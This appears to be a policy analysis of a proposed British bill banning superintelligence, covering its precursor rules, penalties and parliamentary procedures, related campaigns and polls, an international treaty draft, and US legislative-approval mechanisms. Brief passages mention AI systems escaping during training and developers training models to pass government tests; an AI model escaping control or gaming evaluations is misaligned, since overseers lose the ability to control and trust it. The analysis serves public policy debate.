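Much of the draft deals with precursors to superintelligence, which it sorts into resources, skills and "accelerants". The home secretary must list each precursor in regulations before the rules for it take effect, and the draft specifies the first entries.

| Kind | Meaning | First entries | Legal effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Resource | A measurable, essential input to building a superintelligence | Compute, meaning the capacity of AI chips | Suppliers keep records and report suspicions; buying and using it stays legal |
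| Skill | An ability whose growth suggests that a system is getting closer to superintelligence | Hacking, harmful manipulation of people, obtaining money, and developing weapons or other high-risk technology | Developers must take precautions against improving it; doing so by design is a crime |
| Accelerant | A research goal that would make superintelligence significantly more likely or feasible | Automated AI research and development | Pursuing it is a crime |

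The rules on compute resemble the checks that banks make on their customers. The home secretary would designate suppliers of computing power, starting with those that hold a significant share of the national total. Designated suppliers would record who uses their chips, how much and, as far as they know, for what. Every supplier, designated or not, would have to report any customer it suspected of breaking the law. The draft sets no limit on how much computing power a company may use.

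The skills count only if a system has them "independently", with no meaningful human control over the important steps. Harmful manipulation is also narrower than the Sanders–Casar bill's capacity to "deceive humans", because it covers only persuading people to do things that would foreseeably cause serious harm, which would exclude a poker program that bluffs. The skill of acquiring money is much more likely to affect ordinary businesses. It covers obtaining enough funds or revenue, without human direction, to pay for staff, services or infrastructure, so it might include an AI agent that runs an online shop well.

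Under the Sanders–Casar bill, merely possessing a model with a precursor trait is illegal. ControlAI's draft restricts *material improvements* in a skill, so companies could generally keep using the models they already have. An improvement is material if an expert in evaluating AI would see a meaningful increase in the system's ability.

The British bill is unclear about what the expert should compare a new model with. If the baseline is the same model before training, which can't hack at all, even a model far weaker than those already on sale would count as an improvement. Using the developer's previous model as the baseline would favor established companies over newcomers, who have no previous model. The bill needs to specify a baseline, as S. 5616 did by choosing a person working without any frontier model.

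The ban on automated research applies when AI shapes the aims, designs or methods of AI development and no person has specified or approved them before each material stage. A company could therefore use AI heavily in its research if its staff made or approved the main decisions. Like a "skinny bill" aimed at activities, this ban would be easier to police than one on a model's capacity to do research. But the draft doesn't require a real review, so staff could comply by approving every proposal without reading it.

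### Offences and penalties

A person commits the main offence by intentionally engaging in activities designed to develop a superintelligence or make its development easier, or by acting with reckless disregard for the risk of doing so. Deploying or operating a superintelligence is a separate offence, as is work on an accelerant.

All of these carry the same maximum penalties:

- An individual can go to prison for life. The Sanders–Casar maximum is 20 years.
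- A company can be fined £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, and up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each further day.
- The court must order the offender to forfeit relevant model weights, data, code and hardware, and must normally have them destroyed.

For a company with £30 billion in yearly turnover, the main fine could reach £3 billion and the daily fine about £4.1 million. Both fines rise with turnover, so even the largest developers would find them hard to treat as a business expense.

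Anyone, including an employee, who is partly responsible for a company's offence or takes part in work that contributes to it also commits the offence. A judge would consider the person's seniority and any steps they took to reduce the danger, so a junior engineer would be unlikely to receive a life sentence.

Lesser offences include hiding information and disobeying an order to stop work, each punishable by up to two years in prison. Failing to take the required precautions would carry a fine, and the home secretary would set the maximum by regulation. However, the clause on that fine refers to the wrong subsection, one about the minister's duty to review the precautions. Read literally, the clause would leave the offence without a penalty. A court would probably correct such an obvious mistake, but it would be safer for Parliament to fix it.

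### Why only a new Act could allow superintelligence

The main ban has no exception for authorised research. Under it, the home secretary can inspect, restrict and stop work, but can't permit anyone to develop a superintelligence. A company can't defend itself by pointing to a voluntary safety code or to the benefits it hoped to produce. Prosecutors might choose not to bring a case, but that would not make the work legal.

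The bans also bind the Crown, meaning the government and its departments. The bill needs a clause saying so because an Act usually binds the Crown only if its text makes that clear. The Ministry of Defence and the intelligence agencies would therefore need a new Act of Parliament before building a superintelligence, just as a private company would.

Enforcing the law against the government would be harder. The draft's parts on prohibitions and precursors expressly bind the Crown, but the part on penalties and inspections does not. If a department broke the ban, a court could probably declare its conduct unlawful and order it to stop, but might not be able to fine it. The home secretary, who is supposed to enforce the ban, would belong to the government breaking it. An independent inspector with access to secret projects would be a useful addition.

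Requiring a new Act to lift the ban is a lower barrier in Britain than it would be in the United States. A government with a Commons majority can usually pass its bills, no president can veto them, and the House of Lords can delay most of them for only about a year. A determined government could therefore repeal the ban fairly quickly. But it would have to do so openly and win votes in Parliament, whereas a minister with a licensing power could approve a project in private.

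### Parliament's part in the rest

Regulations under the draft bill follow the negative procedure by default, so they stand unless Parliament objects, which it very rarely does. A few decisions require a vote, and for some others, Parliament only receives a document.

| Decision | Parliament's part | If Parliament does nothing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Allowing superintelligence | Passing a new Act | The ban continues |
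| Listing the precursors that the draft names | Negative procedure | The listing stands |
| Adding another resource | Negative procedure | The addition stands |
| Adding another skill or accelerant | Affirmative procedure | The addition fails |
| Setting precautions for developers | Receiving an assessment, then the negative procedure | The precautions stand |
| Taking a designated compute supplier off the register | Affirmative procedure | The supplier stays on |
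| Suspending a company's work, or giving a first emergency direction | None | The order stands |
| Renewing an emergency direction | Receiving a statement of reasons | The renewal stands |

Another numbering mistake puts the requirement for a vote on new accelerants in doubt. The draft applies the affirmative procedure to regulations under "subsection (5)", but the power to add accelerants is in subsection (4). The drafters seem to have merged two subsections without updating later references. If a court took the text literally, the negative procedure would apply, and a minister could create a new crime punishable by up to life in prison without a vote.

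The regulations on precautions are probably the most important for developers. They must cover filtering training data, avoiding rewards for dangerous behaviour, and watching for harmless abilities that improve dangerous ones. For example, a model that understands software well is also better at finding ways to break it. A strict home secretary could use these rules to restrict much of the training that makes models useful, though the burden on a developer must be proportionate to the risk.

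Before making these regulations, the home secretary must formally present a "precautionary assessment" to Parliament. It must describe the threats and how each precaution would reduce them, and explain why the precautions are adequate together and no more restrictive than necessary. The home secretary must review it at least every six months. This would give MPs better evidence than they usually have for objecting to regulations. But presenting the assessment doesn't lead to a debate or a vote, so the regulations would take effect even if the assessment were weak.

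The draft therefore requires a parliamentary vote to add a fifth skill to the list, but not to set the precautions developers must take for the first four. Setting those precautions may well affect more companies. If the drafters wanted Parliament to approve the major choices, they could apply the affirmative procedure to the first set of precautions and to any large change to them.

The draft also sets no deadline for the first regulations, although it gives the home secretary six months to set up schemes for self-reporting and whistle-blowing. The ban on superintelligence would start three months after the bill became law, but the rules on precursors would not cover anything until the home secretary listed which technologies counted as precursors. A home secretary who disliked the scheme could delay the regulations, and Parliament could do little except object. Someone might have to ask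 a court to enforce the duty to make them.

### A training run that improves hacking

Suppose that after the regulations take effect, a company in London trains a model to write software. Before the training, the model could break into 2 of 50 test networks without human help, and afterwards it can break into 15. An expert would almost certainly call that a material improvement.

If the company wanted the model to become better at hacking, it has probably committed the main offence, even if it planned to sell the model to businesses that test their own defences. The draft treats training designed to improve a listed skill as work designed to help develop a superintelligence, however far the model is from being one. Government researchers who trained a model further to find out how dangerous it could become might have the same problem, because the ban applies to the Crown. An exception for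 defensive security work and official testing would be sensible, but it would introduce a form of permission that the drafters left out.

If the improvement was accidental, prosecutors would have to show recklessness. That normally requires proof of a substantial risk, but here the court would presume the risk because the skill improved. The draft is unclear on whether the company could rebut this presumption, but a court would probably let it try.

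Prosecutors would still have to prove that the company failed to consider the risk properly, or went ahead when a reasonable developer with the same knowledge and resources would not have. The company's conduct during the run would matter a great deal:

- **It ignored the required precautions.** If the breach was connected with the risk, that is enough to establish recklessness unless there is evidence to the contrary.
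- **It followed them.** This helps, but doesn't guarantee an acquittal. The court must also consider any extra precautions and how foreseeable the result was.
- **It saw a warning and continued.** If a test halfway through showed the model breaking into 9 networks, the decision to carry on would count against the company.

Running the model on isolated computers would be a weak defence under the bill. Precautions count only if they are meant to prevent the development of a superintelligence, whereas isolation manages the danger from one that already exists.

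An engineer on the project could use a separate defence for individuals, but would have to prove that they did not intend to take part in such work, had no reasonable way of knowing about it, and took all reasonable steps to avoid it. Someone who had read the halfway test results would struggle to prove the second point. The company might get some protection by reporting the accident itself, but how much would depend on the self-reporting scheme, which the home secretary would write.

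The home secretary could stop the work in two ways, without asking a court or Parliament first. To issue a suspension notice, the home secretary must reasonably believe that the company has broken the rules or is likely to, and that continuing the work creates a material risk of contributing to a superintelligence. An emergency direction doesn't require any breach, but the home secretary must reasonably believe that it is necessary and that the model's hacking ability has reached, or is approaching, a level that poses a material risk to national security.

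An emergency direction lasts up to six months. The home secretary can renew it any number of times, after a review and a statement of reasons to Parliament. A suspension notice has no maximum length and needs no statement, so a minister who wanted to avoid parliamentary attention would have a reason to use one instead. Applying the same six-month limit to both would remove that incentive. To give Parliament a real say, a drafter could also require both houses to approve a second renewal before it took effect.

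The company could seek judicial review, in which a judge considers whether the minister acted lawfully. The draft doesn't provide an appeal in which a judge could reconsider whether the model was dangerous.

Inspectors could also test the model themselves and prevent the company from watching the tests or keeping the results. This would stop developers from training models to pass the government's tests, but also make a suspension harder to challenge. One solution would be to show the results to an independent expert appointed by the court.

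The company has no way in this process to ask beforehand whether its training run is legal. Under a licensing law, it could apply, get an answer and rely on it. Under this bill, it has to judge for itself whether an improvement will be material and whether its precautions are good enough, and its managers could face life in prison if a jury disagrees. Many companies would respond by avoiding useful work that was probably legal, or by moving it abroad. The bill could reduce this problem by guaranteeing that nobody is guilty of recklessness if they followed the prescribed precautions and stopped when a test showed a dangerous result.

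### Work outside Britain

The draft applies only to activities in the United Kingdom. It would cover a project if a substantial part of the technical, computational or organisational steps took place there. Google DeepMind, which is headquartered in London, therefore might not escape the law by using a data centre in Texas, though it might if it also moved its research team. An American company that built a superintelligence entirely in California would commit no offence, even though British authorities would be just as vulnerable to it.

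For this reason, the draft also requires the home secretary to seek an international agreement to ban superintelligence worldwide, with inspections and measures to persuade other countries to join. The government would not break the law if other countries refused to agree. It would have to convene or co-convene a ministerial meeting at least twice a year and report annually to Parliament on the negotiations. It would also need plans for what the armed forces, police and intelligence services would do if someone developed a superintelligence anyway.

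### Sobel's case and the government's refusal

Sobel told the Commons that "no company, government or individual" knows how to keep a superintelligence under human control, according to Pinsent Masons. He described such a system as a rogue power inside Britain's own data centres. In a July article for PoliticsHome, *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*, he had cited the Hugging Face break-in and argued that a superintelligence would threaten the country that built it as much as any other.

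If Sobel is right about control, ControlAI's argument for banning superintelligence in one country alone applies to Britain, including its armed forces. But the draft defines superintelligence by what a system can do, so it would also cover a system that its operators controlled perfectly. A government that believed it had solved the control problem would still need a new Act. Supporters could defend this by arguing that the government might be wrong, or might use an obedient superintelligence against its own citizens.

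Sobel accepted that the bill might not produce an international agreement by itself, but thought it would make the government confront the danger. He also wanted Britain to use its 2027 G20 presidency to start negotiations. More than 70 MPs and peers repeated this request in a letter to the prime minister, Andy Burnham.

The government rejected the bill on the day Sobel introduced it. Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reports that the government did not consider a ban the "right approach" but was exploring narrower measures against risks to national security. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records two earlier ministerial statements that suggest why. In January, a minister said that the "vast majority" of AI should be regulated where people use it. In July, a minister told the House of Lords that the government wanted regulation to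 support growth and relied on the AI Security Institute to understand what models could do.

Regulating AI where people use it works well for a hiring tool or a medical scanner, whose harm depends on the setting, but not for a system that could escape during training, before it has any users. The minister's wording allowed for an exception, so the government could support controls on a few very dangerous systems without abandoning its general policy.

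By the end of November, Burnham had moved closer to Sobel's view of the danger but still disagreed on the remedy. He told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that the AI Security Institute had written to him about companies using AI to build their next models. The letter cited evidence that this was speeding up development, according to the transcript in Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). ControlAI's draft would make some of that work a crime. Burnham instead called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026).

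## Campaigns that enlist parliamentarians

Sobel's bill is part of a wider campaign against superintelligence. The campaign's best-known text is a one-sentence statement published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from AI. The signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence that would last at least until two conditions hold. There must be a "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and the public must strongly support the decision to go ahead.

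The early signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the Trump ally Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and Prince Harry. More than 32,000 people had signed by the time Zvi Mowshowitz discussed it in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*.

### A ban with two conditions and nobody to judge them

FLI's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), doesn't specify who would decide whether either condition holds, and mentions no legislature, referendum or treaty body. Bengio wanted the public to have "a much stronger say" in such decisions, but didn't specify how. Anthony Aguirre, FLI's executive director, complained that AI developers had never asked humanity whether their plans were acceptable, and added, "We did", referring to an opinion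 poll.

Scientific consensus is no easier to certify. A government could ask a national academy or an international panel, or survey AI researchers, and these methods might give different answers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 survey of people at leading AI conferences. In that survey, 38% saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at everything. The other 62% did not, and it is unclear whether a majority of that size would count as a "broad" consensus.

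The two conditions are also only a minimum, so a legislature could keep the ban after both were met without contradicting the statement. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed it, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures. On that reading, the statement describes an approval requirement but doesn't name who would give approval.

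Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, said the statement was counterproductive, because nobody would enjoy signing a version detailed enough to put into practice. Sriram Krishnan, then a White House adviser, agreed and called it a "Stop AI" letter. As Mowshowitz understood them, both thought that only a global organisation with essentially unchecked power could enforce such a ban. Ball was especially worried that the ban would last until someone proved superintelligence safe, because he couldn't see how existing research could continue in the meantime. He said he would have stayed silent about a call never to build it.

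Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, was surprised by this, since he had assumed the condition was there to win over people like Ball. The writer Scott Alexander replied that people can first declare a shared aim and then work out specific plans. Max Tegmark, FLI's president, compared the statement with the campaign against child labour, whose supporters were right to want a ban before anyone had defined "child" or "labour".

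Tegmark's comparison is a good defence of a public statement, but a law needs more detail. Britain's Factory Act of 1833 barred children under nine from most textile mills and created inspectors to enforce the limit. A ban on superintelligence would need similar detail, including a named body that could declare the conditions met.

### What the polls asked

FLI released a poll on public buy-in alongside the statement. For *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), Bryson Gillette interviewed 2,000 US adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. The margin of error was 2.2 percentage points. Respondents first read a description of "superhuman AI" as AI that significantly exceeds the best human performance at virtually all mental tasks. The description mentioned both enormous benefits and extreme risks.

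FLI reported that 64% of adults did not want superhuman AI until scientists agreed that it was safe and controllable. According to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, that figure combines 34% who would accept it after such agreement with 30% who thought nobody should ever develop it. Transformer's publisher receives money from FLI. Scientific agreement would presumably not persuade the 30%, so support for lifting a ban could not exceed 70% unless some of them changed their minds.

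Tegmark's claim that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence" overstates the result. Only 5% wanted companies to develop it as quickly as possible, but the remaining 95% included undecided people and people content with development through normal business processes.

Respondents could also support several policies at once. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development and 64% supported an immediate pause until developers prove the technology safe. Regulating AI like software, presumably a lighter approach, was more popular overall than the pause, so not all of the 64% who supported a pause would choose it over the alternatives.

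When the pollsters asked who should decide whether and how to develop advanced AI, international scientific organisations came first, closely followed by national regulatory agencies, then independent scientific organisations, and then the companies themselves. FLI's summary of the answers doesn't mention Congress.

A later poll, *AI Principles* (2026), tested almost the same wording as the statement. FLI appears to have sponsored this one too. It surveyed 1,004 likely US voters online on 19 and 20 February 2026, with a margin of error of 4.7 points. On whether the law should prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support, 45% of respondents agreed strongly, 24% agreed somewhat, 9% disagreed and 24% were unsure. More, 83%, agreed with the general principle that humanity must remain in control of AI.

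In the same poll, people chose between two short statements about power over AI, and 69% preferred the one in which the public guides "big decisions". However, that statement also opposed monopolies and promised to share AI's benefits widely, so it isn't clear which part people liked. The public might "guide" decisions through a vote in Congress, a referendum, or merely a consultation.

In *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) of RAND, a policy research organisation, asked about trust more directly. They surveyed 2,000 US adults in March and April 2025. On a ten-point scale, 78% rated the importance of monitoring the most capable AI systems six or higher. They then asked whom people would trust most "to manage and operate" such systems, and the most common answer was "none of the above".

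More than half of those who chose an institution picked either a multinational or a public-private partnership, ahead of the US government and private firms, even though 72% of respondents had rated American leadership in AI at six or higher. But the options did not include a legislature, and running a system is different from deciding whether a company may release it.

These polls are good evidence that Americans want strict rules for advanced AI, but they provide almost no evidence on whether people want their elected representatives to approve it.

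### How ControlAI recruits legislators, and what they sign

ControlAI recruits legislators mainly through private meetings. It began briefing British parliamentarians in September 2024, according to its paper *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. Usually two staff members attend each meeting, where they explain why superintelligence might cause human extinction and ask the legislator to support a public statement. The group wants to create common knowledge, since a signature shows colleagues that a politician understands the problem and will take a position on it. Of the first 140 briefings, 42% were with members of the House of Commons, 35% with members of the House of Lords and 22% with members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

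Emails from voters have achieved much less. ControlAI's British subscribers sent more than 10,000, but these directly produced only about five to ten signatures, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, an evaluation on the Effective Altruism Forum.

The list passed 100 signatories in December 2025. By 5 May 2026 it had 125, with 93 at Westminster and 32 in the devolved legislatures. ControlAI, with about three full-time advisers, recruited them through more than 160 meetings. The evaluation ranks this among the fastest and most resource-efficient campaigns in recent British politics and recommends more funding. The total is impressive for such a small team, but legislators who accept a meeting may already be sympathetic, and the 93 at Westminster are only about one in fifteen members of the two Houses.

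ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* is also much milder than the group's own policy. Signatories agree that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security" and ask Britain to deliver on "its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". They don't ask for a ban or for Parliament to vote on AI models.

When the list passed 100 names, Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's chief executive, said that countries should prohibit superintelligence and restrict the technologies that lead to it (Friedman, 2025, *More Than 100 UK Lawmakers Back Call for Regulations on Advanced AI*). Some of the legislators on the list agreed, but others wanted something different. Viscount Camrose, a former AI minister on the list, has called for explicit regulation, off-switches and independent oversight, according to TechRepublic's *UK Politicians Push for Tougher AI Controls*.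 A licensing law could provide all three without a ban.

On 11 September 2026, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to Burnham asking him to back Sobel's bill. Their request is better evidence of support for a ban. Stan (2026) reports in *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban* that the signatories included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. Under the bill, only a new Act could permit superintelligence, so they also indirectly supported leaving that decision to Parliament, but they did not ask for Parliament to approve each new model.

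ControlAI has also taken the campaign abroad. Andrea Miotti's *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report* credits the campaign with a series of hearings in the Canadian Parliament, whose witnesses included Miotti, Tegmark and Aguirre. More than 30 Canadian legislators had joined the campaign by June 2026.

### What peers asked for in the House of Lords

The Lords discussed superintelligence twice in early 2026, in a short debate on 8 January and in questions to a minister on 3 February. Neither procedure ends in a vote, so members could give their views without having to agree on a text.

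Lord Fairfax, a Conservative, opened the January debate and thanked ControlAI for helping him prepare his speech (Parallel Parliament, 2026). He asked the government to recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent its development in Britain and champion an international ban. Lord Goldsmith, another Conservative, supported a prohibition "unless and until we know how it can be controlled". His condition resembles FLI's requirement for scientific consensus, but does not include FLI's requirement for public buy-in.

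Other members wanted regulation. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, called for binding legislation with clear mandates, and Baroness Kidron wanted a more powerful AI Security Institute. Lord Colgrain objected that the government had promised binding rules and then stalled, leaving companies unable to plan.

Baroness Harding's suggestion came closest to giving Parliament a role in setting limits. She wanted an inquiry like the one Mary Warnock led on human embryology from 1982 to 1984, with ethicists and social scientists as well as technical experts. Warnock's committee proposed that researchers should not keep a human embryo alive for more than 14 days. Parliament settled the moral question by putting that limit into law in 1990, and a licensing authority now decides individual applications for research within it. This approach would be difficult to copy for AI because nobody has a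 measure of how dangerous a model is that is as simple as counting days.

Lord Leong, speaking for the government, said it would be very difficult to cover everything in a single AI bill, and repeated that most AI should be regulated where people use it. Clement-Jones interrupted to ask whether this gave developers of general AI "a free pass". Leong replied that the government was still working out which level to regulate, from infrastructure and data to the models.

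In February, Baroness Berger asked when the government would regulate AI and said it should be independently tested before and after deployment. Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, later described her as leading efforts on the issue through ControlAI. The testing she called for in February would be a participation requirement unless models had to pass.

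Leong answered, "We will legislate where necessary", according to Parallel Parliament's record of the exchange. Viscount Colville next asked whether Britain might copy California's requirement that developers publish an assessment of catastrophic risks before a release. Leong said the government must do more, but then talked about investment and skills. Nobody in the February session called for a ban or a parliamentary vote on AI systems.

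### Who could end an international halt

Two proposals for a worldwide halt name a decision-maker, but neither gives that role to a legislature. PauseAI, a protest movement that began in the Netherlands in 2023, wants governments to stop the training of the most powerful general AI systems until developers know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. It proposes a treaty and an international agency that would approve large training runs and new deployments. "Democratic control" suggests a role for elected bodies, but PauseAI doesn't specify in this demand who would confirm that such control exists.

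The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California is much more precise. The institute's researchers have argued for years that superintelligence would probably kill everyone. Their treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the threshold in S. 2938. Countries would move all large groups of AI chips into monitored sites. The treaty would also restrict some AI research, because better algorithms could make a limit on computing ineffective.

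An Executive Council would govern the treaty. The United States and China would be its first members, and it could admit others. A technical body under a director-general would handle the details.

| Decision | Who makes it | If they don't agree or don't act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Allowing a training run between 10^22 and 10^24 operations | American and Chinese inspectors, both in writing | The run can't start |
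| Changing the thresholds | The technical body, subject to a veto by either council member | Unclear; the draft gives members a veto but also calls the changes proposals |
| Changing a threshold urgently for security reasons | The director-general alone | The change lapses after 30 days |
| Amending the treaty to end the halt | The Executive Council, by consensus | The halt continues |

The paper suggests conditions for lifting the halt, including a research field with years of success at making AI systems follow human intentions, and strong controls on misuse. These conditions appear in the paper's discussion but not in the treaty's articles, so the American and Chinese governments could agree to end the halt without meeting any of them. Other countries could recommend amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but the council could ignore their advice. Britain's Parliament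 would have no say in the treaty's future, although it could keep a ban of its own.

Scher and colleagues argue that consensus protects the halt from short-term pressure to weaken it. Consensus would also let China stop the United States from resuming development, which would make it hard to win the Senate's support. A country could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters. If it then worked towards superintelligence, other countries could respond with sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, military strikes.

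Congress would have more influence than the draft treaty suggests. Two-thirds of the Senate would have to consent before the United States joined the treaty, and Congress would probably need to pass a law applying the limits to American companies, as it did in 1998 for the Chemical Weapons Convention. That law would remain in force after the council ended the halt unless Congress repealed it or had tied it to the treaty. A drafter who wanted legislators to make the final decision on lifting the limits could therefore leave any automatic end date out of the law.

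The paper acknowledges that the plan would give up useful AI and the American lead, and would create some risk of authoritarian abuse. It answers the last point by arguing that, without a treaty, one to ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. That is a strong argument against doing nothing, but it doesn't justify a council of two governments that answers to no elected assembly. The paper also accepts that the political will for its treaty does not yet exist, and suggests starting with smaller steps such as sharing information about AI hardware.

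### The British government's position

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". ControlAI's campaign statement takes advantage of that promise, because a Labour MP who signs the statement is only asking the government to do what the manifesto said. No bill had appeared by December 2025, when the responsible department told critics that existing rules already covered AI, according to Westminster Brief. The government was also under pressure from the Trump administration to let American companies develop AI in Britain.

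In September 2026, a parliamentary committee called for a dedicated AI bill. In a speech on 30 November, Burnham warned that AI might soon begin improving itself without human direction, and announced that he would chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. The Prime Minister's Office said Britain would use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact", an agreement covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use of AI.

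The campaigners had asked for British leadership on an international agreement, so this is a partial success for them. But the Compact's announced subjects do not include a ban, and "independent checks" could mean anything from a voluntary test to a licence. Burnham's commitment that humans must keep control also does not specify which humans, so control by a company's own managers would satisfy it.

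Parliament's role would depend on whether the agreement is a treaty. The government must normally give Parliament 21 sitting days to consider a treaty before ratifying it, and the Commons can vote repeatedly to delay ratification. If the Compact is only a political declaration, ministers can sign it without this procedure, but would still need a new law or existing powers to make companies comply.

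Burnham indicated that the international principles should come before a British bill, as Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). A British bill would not need President Trump's agreement, but waiting for the principles could delay it for a long time, because the G20 works by consensus and Trump opposes global controls on AI.

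## Drafting a law that requires a legislative vote

A law can require a company to wait for a legislative vote before it trains or releases advanced AI. How much control this gives the legislature depends on the drafting, especially on what happens if legislators never vote. Congress and Parliament have used such votes for decades on arms sales, nuclear waste and ordinary regulations, so drafters can check most of their choices against that experience.

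### What legislators vote on

A vote on each system gives legislators the most control and puts every member on record about a particular product. Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi proposed this approach for AI chip exports in August 2025. According to Congress.wiki, his bill would allow an export to China only if the Commerce Department cleared it after a security review and Congress then passed a joint resolution for that shipment.

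Congress has voted before on whether to allow an individual dangerous project. In 2002 Nevada objected to a plan to bury nuclear waste at Yucca Mountain, and under a 1982 law the plan could continue only if Congress passed a joint resolution approving the site. The House voted 306 to 117 in favour, the Senate agreed, and President George W. Bush signed the resolution about three and a half months after Nevada's objection. But Congress was considering one site, which engineers had studied for two decades. If five AI developers each released three models a year, Congress would need to pass 15 resolutions a year. If the Senate debated each for ten hours, it would spend 150 hours, or almost four working weeks, on them, and companies would also lobby against the approval of each other's products.

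Congress could instead vote on a class of systems. It might decide, for example, whether anyone may build AI that can carry out an entire cyberattack on a well-defended network without human help. If Congress voted to allow it, an agency would license individual models in that class. Legislators would decide how much risk the public should accept and leave specialists to evaluate the test results. The weakness of this approach is that companies could game the definition of the class, as they could game a fixed set of tests under the Sanders–Casar bill.

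A vote on a threshold, like the one S. 2938 requires for new definitions, determines which developers must apply for permission but not whether they get it.

The broadest option is a vote on whether to renew the whole scheme. This forces legislators to review it regularly, but it can end a scheme that nearly everyone supports. The House voted 409 to 1 to extend the federal programme for protecting chemical plants from terrorists, but the programme lapsed in July 2023 because one senator objected to passing the extension without a full debate.

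A vote on classes seems best for most purposes. Such votes would be rare enough for members to study the question, and they would still cover the most important decision, which is whether to allow a new kind of danger at all.

### Before training or before release

By the time a model is ready for release, its developer may have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on it and promised it to customers. Legislators would be under considerable pressure to approve it if they voted then. A vote before training avoids much of that pressure, but legislators would have to decide based only on plans and forecasts.

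If Congress votes on classes of models, it can have some of both advantages. It can vote before anyone trains the first model in a class, using evidence from weaker models, and an agency can test each finished model before release. The law would have to cover any model that its developer *expects* to belong to the class. The law should also set rules for models that turn out more capable than expected. For instance, it could require developers to stop using such a model except in supervised tests.

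The resolution should list the acts it allows. Congress might permit training, internal use and paid access but not publication of the weights.

### Why one house cannot decide alone

The Supreme Court's decision in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) rules out the simplest way to keep control, which would be to let either house of Congress veto a release. An immigration judge had suspended the deportation of Jagdish Rai Chadha, a student born in Kenya who had overstayed his visa. The law at the time let either house overturn such a suspension, and in 1975 the House of Representatives did so for Chadha and five other people.

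The Court held that the House had legislated by changing Chadha's legal rights. Under the Constitution, both houses must pass legislation and then present it to the president to sign or veto. Two weeks later the Court applied the same rule to vetoes by both houses acting without the president. A committee can't have a binding veto either.

The ruling greatly weakened Congress's control of arms sales. Congress could previously block a sale by majority votes in both houses, even if the president objected. In 1986 it replaced that power with a joint resolution of disapproval, which the president can veto.

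A joint resolution of approval avoids the problem because it is itself a law. It also lets either house stop a release by voting no. This is constitutional because the ban on unapproved releases already has the force of law, and a house that declines to lift it does not change anyone's rights. Stephen Breyer, then an appeals court judge, pointed out in a 1984 lecture that Congress could use approval laws to reproduce much of the old veto.

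Drafters who include a one-house veto anyway could leave Congress with less control than it started with. In *Chadha* the Court removed the veto from the statute and left the attorney general's power to suspend deportations in place. If the same happened to an AI law, an agency could approve models with no check from Congress. Drafters could prevent this with a clause that ends the agency's approval power if a court strikes down the veto.

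*Chadha* has no equivalent in Britain. An Act of Parliament can give either House its own veto over regulations, and many do.

### How many votes it takes

The House has 435 members and the Senate 100. Suppose everyone votes, and the president favours a release.

If the release needs a joint resolution of approval, either 218 House members or 51 senators can stop it by voting no. Fifty senators would not be enough, because the vice president breaks ties and would presumably side with the president. If the filibuster applies, 41 senators can stop the release by refusing to end debate, which takes 60 votes.

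If a law lets a release go ahead unless Congress passes a joint resolution of disapproval, the president can veto that resolution. Overriding the veto takes two-thirds of each house, which is 290 House members and 67 senators. The release can therefore go ahead if 146 House members or 34 senators support the president.

The results are different if the president opposes the release.

| | President favours the release | President opposes the release |
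| --- | --- | --- |
| The release needs approval | 218 House members or 51 senators can stop it; 41 senators if the filibuster applies | 146 House members or 34 senators can stop it, by sustaining a veto of the approval |
| The release goes ahead unless Congress disapproves | 146 House members or 34 senators can save it, by sustaining a veto of the disapproval | 218 House members or 51 senators can save it; 41 senators if the filibuster applies |

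Under a disapproval rule, a release that the president wants could go ahead even if 289 House members and all 100 senators voted against it. Under an approval rule, 34 senators and a president who opposed a release could block it, even if everyone else in Congress wanted it.

This difference will matter in practice from January 2027, when Democrats control both houses and Donald Trump is still president. The Democratic majorities could block a release he supported under an approval rule, but would need many Republican votes to do so under a disapproval rule.

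### How often legislators say no

Since 1996, the Congressional Review Act has let Congress overturn a federal agency's rule by a joint resolution of disapproval. Ballotpedia's *Congressional Review Act* counts more than 109,000 federal rules and over 500 proposed resolutions between 1996 and March 2025. By December 2025, 42 resolutions had become law (Ballotpedia, 2025), about one for every 2,600 rules.

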